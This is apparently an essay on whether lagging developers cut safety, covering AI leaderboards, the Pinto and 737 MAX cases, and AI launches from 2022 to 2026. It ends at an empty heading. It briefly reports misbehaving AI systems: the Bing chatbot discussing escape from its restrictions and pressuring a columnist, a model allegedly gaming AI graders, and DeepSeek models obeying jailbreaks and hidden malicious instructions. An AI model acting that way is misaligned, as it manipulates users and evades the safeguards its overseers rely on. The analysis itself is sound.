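The comfortable leader in the theoretical models, months ahead of its rivals, fits OpenAI in 2023 and possibly no company since. The top few developers have usually been close to level in public capability.

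### Who led in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The scores in the first row of the table come from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The others come from ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which reports scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers.

| Ranking | Date | First | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
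| Artificial Analysis index | 17 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (62), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60) |
| Arena, all uses | 23–29 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) | Google's Gemini 4 Argon (1,520), Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder (1,512 each) |
| Arena, website coding | 23–29 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (1,822) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (1,820) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,773) |

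Anthropic's best model on the Artificial Analysis index was only eighth in Arena's general ranking, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Arena measures which answers people like, not which model can solve the hardest problems. The differences are also small. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 25-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 means voters preferred the Gemini model about 54 per cent of the time.

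OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). Developers choose which test results to announce, so such claims are weaker evidence than an independent ranking.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index only at the setting that uses the most computing power for each answer. One setting lower, it tied with its closest rivals at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He also thinks that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader rewards, which may not be what the user wanted. AI graders mark several of the tests in the index, so if he is right, Astra's score exaggerates how useful it is.

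### How far behind the laggards are

Since 2023, every model to lead Epoch AI's index has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so researchers often compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each new open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, looks up when a closed model first reached the same score. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports that open-weight models were mostly two to six months behind at release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier.

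The lag then grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best on 3 December 2026, when its lag had reached 93 days. The choice of index also affects the measured lag. Raschka uses an early Artificial Analysis index, kept fixed to compare models over time. Applying his method to Epoch's scores gives a lag of about five months for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 and seven for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June.

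These lags make the Chinese developers laggards on capability, but not hopelessly so. In Liu's model of a race, which uses invented costs and prizes, a follower would keep gambling until it was about nine months behind.

### Models that outsiders cannot see

Rankings cover only models that testers can use, so they may leave out a developer's best model. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. When Google took the record on Epoch's index in March 2025, OpenAI was probably ahead, because it had already had at least an early version of a stronger model for more than three months.

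Safeguards can also hide a model's capability. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with extra protections for public use. When a request looked dangerous, the weaker Opus 4.8 could answer instead, and did so on about 8 per cent of the tasks Artificial Analysis set. A developer that protects its model more heavily may therefore rank lower than it would on the underlying model alone. Anyone who compares rank with safety effort could then wrongly conclude that being behind makes companies careful.

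*AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested the measure as a way to track and pace the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. Base models have finished pre-training but not post-training. The figures therefore give outsiders a partial view of OpenAI's internal progress, since they miss improvements from later training.

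### Computing power, customers and revenue

Computing power is a poor guide to who has the best model. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, more than seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later. Yet Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch labels both estimates "speculative", and each covers one model, not all the chips a company owns. Computing power may be more useful for predicting who will be ahead next year, because a company with more chips can run more experiments.

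A company can trail its rivals on capability and still reach more people. Meta was joint last of the six companies above 50 in July 2026, but it can offer its models to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It earns its money from advertising, so falling behind in AI does not threaten its survival the way it would threaten a start-up's. By the argument about limited liability, Meta has less reason than a poorer laggard to cut safety.

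Customers also care about price. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at about $1 per task, while Astra scored 62 at $4. A business that doesn't need the extra five points will buy Sol, so the company that earns the most may not have the most capable model.

Revenue figures are easy to misread because AI companies often quote a "run rate", a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Suppose Alder earned $5 billion last month and has been growing by 10 per cent a month. Its run rate is $60 billion, but it earned only about $37 billion over the past year. If Birch reports its revenue for the past year instead, the two figures cannot be compared. Figures that journalists get from unnamed sources are even less reliable. The accounts in a share prospectus are the best evidence, because auditors check them.

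User numbers have similar problems. A count of weekly users may include someone who opened an app once, and it does not show how many people pay. It also misses people who use a model through another company's software.

### The position a company believes it holds

A developer acts on the position it thinks it holds, which may be wrong because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose Alder and Birch have each released a model that scores 150 on Epoch's index, and each has an unreleased model that scores 155. If each compares its unreleased model with the other's released one, both will think they are five points ahead, a lead of about four months. If each instead assumes that the other has an unreleased model that scores 160, both will think they are about four months behind. Two level companies could therefore both behave like leaders, or both like laggards. The United States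 overestimated its rival in the missile race, when it hurried to catch up with a Soviet Union that was in fact behind.

What executives say about rivals is some evidence of what they believe, but at a launch they are advertising, and when they ask for regulation or money they may gain by making the race look close. A statement is more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when Sam Altman admitted in November 2026 that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Internal messages that later become public are better evidence, because the senders were not trying to persuade outsiders.

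### A rule for judging launches

To judge whether a developer was ahead, behind or level when it launched a model, an observer can record three things:

1. The developer's rank on the best public measure of capability at the time, and the size of the gap. Rankings published at the time are better than later corrections, because executives could react only to what they had seen. Where no index existed yet, individual test results have to serve.
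2. Its product position, meaning its users, revenue or sales compared with those of its rivals.
3. What its executives said about rivals, preferably in private or against their own interest.

A developer's position is clear only if all three agree. If they conflict, the case should not count as evidence for any theory about leaders or laggards. OpenAI's position in November 2026 is unclear because it was second on the Artificial Analysis index and outside the top ten in Arena's general ranking, while it called its new model the best in the world for scientists.

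## The Ford Pinto and the Boeing 737 MAX

Outsiders rarely see what an AI company's managers wrote to each other before a launch. Two disasters in older industries left better records, because courts and a congressional committee obtained internal documents and questioned the people involved. Ford's Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could burst when another car hit it from behind. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner crashed twice in five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Many people blame both disasters on companies that had fallen behind and cut safety to catch up. The documents support this explanation better for Boeing than for Ford, and neither company was far behind in its industry as a whole.

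### Ford's late small car

In the late 1960s Ford was the second-largest American carmaker, after General Motors, but had no car to match the smallest imports. Volkswagen sold more than 400,000 Beetles in the United States in 1968, its best year there, according to the car website The Autopian. Toyota and Datsun were growing too. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford vice-president, wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Ford was a laggard in very small cars, but only relative to the importers. General Motors released its own small car, the Vega, in September 1970, the same month as the Pinto.

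Estimates of how long Ford took to develop the Pinto vary, so it is unclear exactly how much the company hurried. In *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977), the article that made the car notorious, Mark Dowie wrote that Ford took about 25 months instead of the usual 43. The Autopian dates the start of development to 1967, which would mean it took about three years. Counting from Ford's approval of the project in 1969 gives less than two years.

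The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes a "rush project" in which styling came before engineering and dictated where the fuel tank went. Ford had lost at trial, so the court had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs. Its account is therefore the strongest version of their case that the evidence allows.

According to the court, Ford put the tank behind the rear axle and left only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a collision, far less than in any other American car. Exposed bolts on the axle's gear casing could pierce the tank. In Ford's own tests, the tank leaked in a rear impact at 21 miles per hour. The government had proposed requiring cars to survive such an impact at 20 miles per hour, but the rule was not yet in force.

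Ford also knew of fixes. Modified prototypes passed, including one with a rubber lining in the tank and one with a stronger rear frame. LexPlug's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company Case Brief* puts the fixes at $4 to $15 a car. The most complete package on the court's list cost $15.30, less than 1 per cent of the car's target price, and would have protected the tank at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. According to *1978: Ford Pinto Recall*, Ford had helped to pay for a University of California study that recommended putting the tank above the axle.

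### Would Ford have done it anyway?

Competition could have influenced the Pinto's design through pressure on the schedule or on the price. Dowie stressed the schedule, writing that Ford had already tooled its assembly line when engineers found the problem, so a redesign would have delayed the launch. The car's limits of 2,000 pounds and $2,000 also came from competition with Volkswagen, and they would have discouraged adding steel or parts even on a relaxed schedule.

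But Ford also saved money on safety when it had no launch to rush. In 1971, with the Pinto already on sale, Ford engineers recommended delaying protective linings for the tanks of all its cars from 1974 to 1976, which would save $20.9 million. Most American cars of the period, like the Pinto, had the tank behind the axle. Ford would probably have put the tank there and refused to pay for the linings even if it had not been behind Volkswagen. The rush and the size limits better explain why the Pinto had so much less space around its tank than other cars.

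Historians also disagree about whether anyone at Ford knowingly chose to sell a dangerous car. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew the results and knew of cheap fixes, according to EBSCO's *Court Finds That Ford Ignored Pinto's Safety Problems*. In *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, the sociologists Lee and Ermann (1999) used original documents and interviews to argue that there never was a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle, and that the car was the routine result of separate departments doing their own jobs. Dennis Gioia, who coordinated Ford's recalls in the early 1970s, drove a Pinto himself. He later became a management professor and wrote that he saw no strong reason to recall the car at the time.

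The two accounts are partly compatible, because senior managers could have received the test results without seeing them as unusual. The law did not yet require cars to pass the tests, and many other cars might have failed them.

### The memo and the death toll

The most famous document in the Pinto story is a cost-benefit memo that Ford wrote in 1973, three years after the car's launch. Ford sent it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to argue against a proposed rule. The law professor Gary Schwartz found in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo dealt with fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, not with rear-end collisions, and covered the whole industry's sales of 12.5 million cars and light trucks a year. The popular version, in which Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 a car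 on fixing the Pinto, therefore misdescribes the memo.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

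The $200,000 value for a life came from NHTSA. The memo could not have been the reason for the Pinto's design, because Ford had settled the design years earlier. It does show that Ford was prepared to fight a safety rule across all the cars it made because of the rule's cost.

Dowie wrote that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people who would otherwise have survived, and perhaps as many as 900. By the time of its 1978 investigation, NHTSA had found 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires. Its list was incomplete, so the real number was probably higher, but Schwartz found no good evidence of hundreds of deaths.

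He also compared the Pinto with its rivals. In 1975 and 1976 there were about 310 deaths a year for every million Pintos on the road, compared with 313 for the Toyota Corolla and 374 for the Volkswagen Beetle. Pintos made up 1.9 per cent of all cars and 1.9 per cent of those in fatal accidents with a fire. But they made up about 4 per cent of those in fatal rear-end collisions with a fire, roughly double their share of all cars.

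Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015) summarises the writer Malcolm Gladwell's argument that Ford engineered the Pinto no differently from other cars of its time. This is true of the Pinto's overall safety, which was ordinary for a small car, but goes too far for its fuel tank, which was unusually dangerous.

### What it cost Ford

The *Grimshaw* case began in May 1972, when a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw suffered severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. With the other damages, Ford owed about $6.6 million. Fitting the $15.30 package to the 1.53 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost about $23 million, so Ford would have had to lose four such cases before the fix saved it money.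 Ford also settled other claims and its reputation suffered, but managers in 1970 had little reason to expect an award near $6.6 million.

Ford agreed to the recall in June 1978, after an investigation that followed a petition by the Center for Auto Safety. The Center's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires* gives the numbers. Mechanics fitted a plastic shield in front of the tank and a longer filler pipe. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another crash, in which a van hit a Pinto and killed three teenagers.

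### Boeing's late answer to Airbus

Boeing and Airbus make almost all of the world's large airliners. Airbus delivered 534 aircraft in 2011 and Boeing 477. The next year Boeing delivered 601 and Airbus 588, so they were about level.

Boeing was behind Airbus in one product. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular single-aisle aircraft with engines that burned about 15 per cent less fuel. Airlines ordered more than 1,000 within about seven months. Boeing had been leaning towards a completely new aircraft for the end of the decade. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Half of the Boeing aircraft were to be 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet decided to build. Boeing approved it as the 737 MAX six weeks later, nine months after Airbus had announced the neo. The MAX entered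 service in May 2017, 16 months after its rival.

Boeing was therefore a laggard only in new single-aisle aircraft. It was also close enough to catch up, and the theory of gambling predicts the most risk-taking from firms in that position. But putting new engines on a 1960s design was not a gamble in that theory's sense. A completely new aircraft would have been the riskier choice, because its date and cost were less certain. Boeing chose the more predictable route, as Airbus had with the neo, and putting new engines on an old design is not in itself a cut to safety.

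### A system that pilots did not know about

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6.

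MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) said in a fact sheet that relying on one sensor went against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Competition with Airbus had its clearest effect on pilot training. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots off their normal schedules. Airlines that already flew the A320 could easily move their pilots to the A320neo. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. On Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft, the discount would have totaled $150 million.

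The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) shows what followed from this promise. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more training, and agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2017 it talked the Indonesian airline Lion Air out of simulator training.

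Boeing also had warnings. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the system.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 MCAS pushed down the nose of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

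Poor maintenance contributed to the first crash. Some commentators blamed the pilots, although both captains had more than 5,000 hours of experience on 737s and the crew of the first aircraft had no way of knowing that MCAS existed.

### Pressure, and inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The MAX team had a countdown clock to remind staff of deadlines. The House committee's staff found that employees throughout the programme could see the schedule pressure, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan. That is more reason to question how harshly the report judges people than to doubt the internal messages it reproduces, which Boeing and the FAA handed over.

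The evidence that Boeing rushed is weaker for MCAS than for the 737 MAX programme as a whole. The best-documented motive for keeping quiet about MCAS was to avoid pilot training, and Boeing would have had that motive even with more time. The committee also described tired workers and rising output at Boeing's Renton factory, but investigators did not trace either crash to an assembly fault.

The FAA relied on Boeing employees to do much of the checking. About 1,500 of them had authority to approve work on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff supervised them. In 2013, one of them agreed to the plan for how to describe MCAS. In Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure. The FAA itself also failed when it let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, despite estimating that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life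 if Boeing did not fix the plane.

Another official panel, a special committee appointed by the Department of Transportation, was much less critical. It concluded in 2020 that the certification system was sound and that treating the MAX as a new type of aircraft would not have made it safer. This fits the House committee's observation that an aircraft that complied with the rules still crashed twice, so stricter enforcement of the same rules might not have been enough.

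### What Boeing would have done without Airbus

Boeing might not have understood the danger. Its chief engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, but prosecutors said senior managers had not been involved. A jury acquitted one of the pilots the following year.

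Hiding MCAS also seems to have been against Boeing's own interests. The crashes cost it more than $20 billion, so saving $150 million on the Southwest contract was worthwhile only if hiding MCAS added less than 0.75 per cent to the chance of such a loss. If a training requirement had also lost Boeing $2 billion in other orders, the threshold would have been almost 11 per cent. The committee's report gives no evidence that anyone made this calculation. Competition can cause a safety cut even when nobody knows that they are making one, because staff who are trying to avoid a training requirement have a reason not to ask how dangerous a new system is.

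Many former employees and commentators instead blame a culture of cost-cutting, which they trace to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Boeing's handling of a fault it discovered in 2017, after the MAX had entered service, supports their view. A cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing decided to leave the fault until 2020. It had no launch to hurry for at that point. Limited liability does not explain its behaviour either, because Boeing had plenty of money and spent more than $40 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019.

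The committee's report contains a rough substitute for the missing comparison. Boeing also put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46, and that version used both sensors. Boeing knew how to build the safer system and built it for a customer that did not require the aircraft to feel like an older 737. The comparison is imperfect because the Air Force sets its own requirements, but it suggests that Boeing would probably have used a safer design on the MAX, or at least told pilots about MCAS, if it had not been trying to match the neo's easy training. Boeing might well have neglected the alert anyway.

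### Looking only at disasters

People study the development of the Pinto and the MAX so closely because both proved unsafe, so the two cases are poor evidence of how often laggards cut safety or how often cutting it leads to disaster. Suppose companies launch 100 products to catch up with a rival and rush 80 of them, and 5 per cent of both the rushed and the unrushed products end in disaster. Four of the five disasters will follow a rushed launch. Someone who looked only at the disasters would blame hurry, although it made no difference in this example.

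Hindsight also changes how people read the documents. Most large engineering projects have staff who complain about the schedule and an engineer who has raised a concern, but investigators look for such complaints and concerns only after a crash.

Airbus is a useful comparison because it was once behind Boeing in a different product. Boeing launched the long-range 787 in 2004, and airlines liked it. Airbus first offered a modified A330. Customers said this was not good enough, and in 2006 Airbus started again with a new design, the A350. It entered service in January 2015, more than three years after the 787 and later than Airbus had planned. No passenger died in an A350 crash in the plane's first ten years of service.

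In this case the leader, Boeing, had the safety problem. In January 2013 batteries on two 787s overheated and one caught fire, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than three months. The next month Airbus replaced the A350's planned lithium-ion batteries with an older, heavier kind, partly to avoid a delay if regulators changed their rules. Airbus could learn from Boeing's accident because it was behind. Airbus's customers also had a large influence. They refused a quick modification of an existing plane in 2006, whereas American Airlines ordered one from Boeing in 2011.

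One careful laggard doesn't show that laggards are usually careful, but disasters have also followed launches by leaders and level rivals. Britain's de Havilland was the leader when it launched the first jet airliner, the Comet, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air from metal fatigue. In the early 1970s McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed were level rivals with similar three-engined airliners. A cargo door blew off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1972, and an engineer at the company that built the fuselage warned in a memo that it would happen again. It did in 1974, near Paris, killing 346 people. To work out which position is the most dangerous, researchers would have to count every airliner launched from each one, including the many that never crashed.

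## AI launches by developers that were behind, 2022 to 2026

As with airliners, nobody has counted how many AI launches each kind of developer rushed. The known cases can show how a company that is behind ends up cutting safety, but not how often companies do so.

A developer that is behind may have a safety lapse because it is hurrying to catch up, because its managers care little about safety, or because it lacks money, staff or chips. Only the first counts as safety cutting. A company that cuts safety to catch up would probably be more careful before the rival appears, while one whose managers care little would probably behave the same way at every launch. A company short of resources would probably skip expensive steps, such as uplift trials, but still publish the results it has, because writing a report takes few resources.

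### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which Microsoft's partner OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush the launch without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The chatbot soon argued with users, discussed how to escape its restrictions, and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. In response, Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

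OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so waiting for the finished model would have delayed Microsoft by about five weeks. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that the company had not launched on "the first day I saw it" because it needed to build a "safety harness". He also suggested that some problems appear only when real people use a system. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had warned specifically about inaccurate and bizarre answers, so at least some of the trouble was foreseeable.

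The motive was probably search advertising. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* suggests that Microsoft hurried to get more people to use Bing, which then handled about 3 per cent of the world's searches, against more than 90 per cent for Google. Nadella said at the time that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Microsoft had plenty of money, so a lack of it does not explain the lapse. But Microsoft was a laggard only in search. Its chatbot ran on a stronger model than any then available to the public, so Microsoft's position under the rule for judging launches was unclear.

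### Google's Bard

Google had done much of the research behind modern chatbots but had held back from building one into its main products, partly because of ethical concerns. After ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red". In March 2023 the company released a chatbot called Bard.

Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, according to a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in The Star as *Google's rush to win in AI led to ethical lapses, employees say* (2023). Nearly 7,000 employees saw an internal note in February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, according to Futurism's *AI ethics has taken a back seat*.

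Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled a risk evaluation by her staff, who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. The review did not stop or delay the launch of Bard, which Google called an experiment.

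This is the best evidence that trying to catch up led a developer to cut safety, because Google can be compared with itself before ChatGPT, when it was cautious but had the same wealth and much the same managers. The investigation drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, so it doesn't depend on one unhappy person's account.

Google was behind on all three parts of the rule. GPT-4 had come out a week before Bard, ChatGPT had far more users than any rival, and the "code red" shows that Google's managers thought they were behind. But Google was also the leader in search, and its managers feared chatbots would replace searches. The same evidence also supports the view that leaders hurry when a rival threatens their main business.

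Google's hurry to launch Bard was expensive even in the short run. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by a hedge fund, was clearly a laggard when it released its model R1 in January 2025. It had few users outside China, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the year before that Chinese AI could not keep following others for ever. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out as a preview four months earlier.

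Within days, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 with 50 harmful requests, using an automated method of bypassing safeguards. R1 complied with all 50. OpenAI's older GPT-4o complied with 86 per cent, Meta's largest Llama model with 96 per cent and o1 with 26 per cent. R1's safeguards were poor compared with those of o1, its direct rival, but not much worse than those of some American models that companies were still selling.

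The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published broader tests in September 2025. Testers used a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past safeguards. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, a later version of R1, then complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. AI agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their material. The government had a political interest in the result, and its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Still, the gap is too large for bias alone to explain, and the earlier tests support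 the same conclusion.

In a *Nature* article that month, DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that the filters it ran alongside the model made its service much safer. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those filters.

The tests measured how well DeepSeek's safeguards worked, not how much effort it put into them, so they don't show that it skipped a step it would otherwise have taken. The safeguards may have been weak because DeepSeek lacked resources, since Liang said that it was short of advanced chips, though not of money. But training a model to refuse requests takes few chips compared with training the model itself. DeepSeek was also able to control what its models said, since it made them follow the Chinese government's line. CAISI found that they repeated official narratives four times as often as American models did.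 The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek put more effort into restrictions that its own government enforced than into those that foreign testers wanted.

Weak safeguards did not keep users away. CAISI found that use of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card at release, although it had promised the US government in 2023 and an international summit in 2024 that it would report on the safety of its major models, according to Fortune (2025). Google published a six-page card 22 days later, on 16 April. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager".

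Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow regularly, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had replaced the card. The new introduction still promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, but Google had removed the sentence about reports on dangerous capabilities. A longer report followed in late June.

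In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google told Fortune (2025) that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google did not say in its statement when those testers had received the model, which matters because tests that finish after a launch cannot delay it.

Google's proven lapse is therefore that it reported its test results late and in little detail. It may have run every test it would have run without rivals. Late reports still matter, because outsiders cannot check a company's judgement until it publishes its results.

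Google's position also changed with the launch. While it was preparing Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI led on capability and had far more chatbot users. At launch, the model took first place on Epoch AI's index. Google was therefore a laggard when it made its decisions but a leader when it published nothing, so under the rule the case counts for neither group.

A few weeks later Google reported that its smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1 and 9.6 per cent worse than the previous version on two automated safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Το νέο μοντέλο AI της Google εμφανίζει χαμηλότερες επιδόσεις στην ασφάλεια*. Google attributed part of the fall to false alarms and part to the model following instructions more closely, including instructions it should have refused. Customers generally want models that follow instructions closely, so competition may weaken safeguards even when developers are not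 rushing to release.

### Meta's Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors in January that the goal for Llama 4 was to lead, which implies that Meta was not yet leading. The models trailed the best closed ones, especially in reasoning. Whether Meta was also behind in users is harder to judge, because hundreds of millions of people could use its assistant through WhatsApp and Facebook without choosing it over ChatGPT.

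The scandal that followed was about performance. Meta had entered a conversation-tuned version in the Arena ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version later came 32nd. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test answers.

Unlike Google 11 days earlier, Meta published model cards with its launch. They described tests for help with weapons, harm to children and cyberattacks. The tests may have been too short, but there is no good evidence that Meta skipped any. A laggard under pressure can evidently exaggerate what its model can do without rushing its safety tests. Customers and competitors noticed the exaggeration, which they could check by using the model, but they had no simple way to check how long Meta had tested for dangerous abilities.

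### Grok 4 and what came after

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4* reported that the model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. xAI had far fewer users than OpenAI, so its position was unclear.

xAI published no account of its safety testing at launch, and it did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI pointed out that even DeepSeek published such documents, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Both men worked for competitors, but they were right that xAI had published no such document. It released a model card in August.

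The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI blamed Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), which had told it not to be afraid of offending people. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted in Willison (2025), argued that a small change to the prompt could not make other companies' models behave like this. If he is right, xAI had trained Grok with weaker safeguards than those companies used.

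xAI's attitude to safety explains this case better than its position in the race does. Fortune found that xAI had not disclosed safety testing for earlier versions of Grok either, when its models were further behind. xAI had also missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety policy. Lack of money is a poor explanation, because xAI used far more computing power to train Grok 4 than OpenAI used for GPT-5, and a safety report costs almost nothing by comparison. But Musk advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals, possibly to attract their customers. xAI was only two years old and had always been behind on users, so it may have been trying to catch up the whole time.

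The failures continued as Grok's rivals moved ahead. In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users got Grok to undress people, including some children, in photographs. X restricted the feature, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that later in 2026 Ireland's data protection regulator got X to stop training AI on information about third parties that X's agent, Grok Bot, had collected from users.

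SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, advertised safety improvements in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). On the Vals Index, which tests models on finance, law, coding and tax work, SpaceX's Grok 4.7 scored 55, while the best model scored 69. If the improvements are real, the company became more careful as it fell behind.

### A delay at Meta

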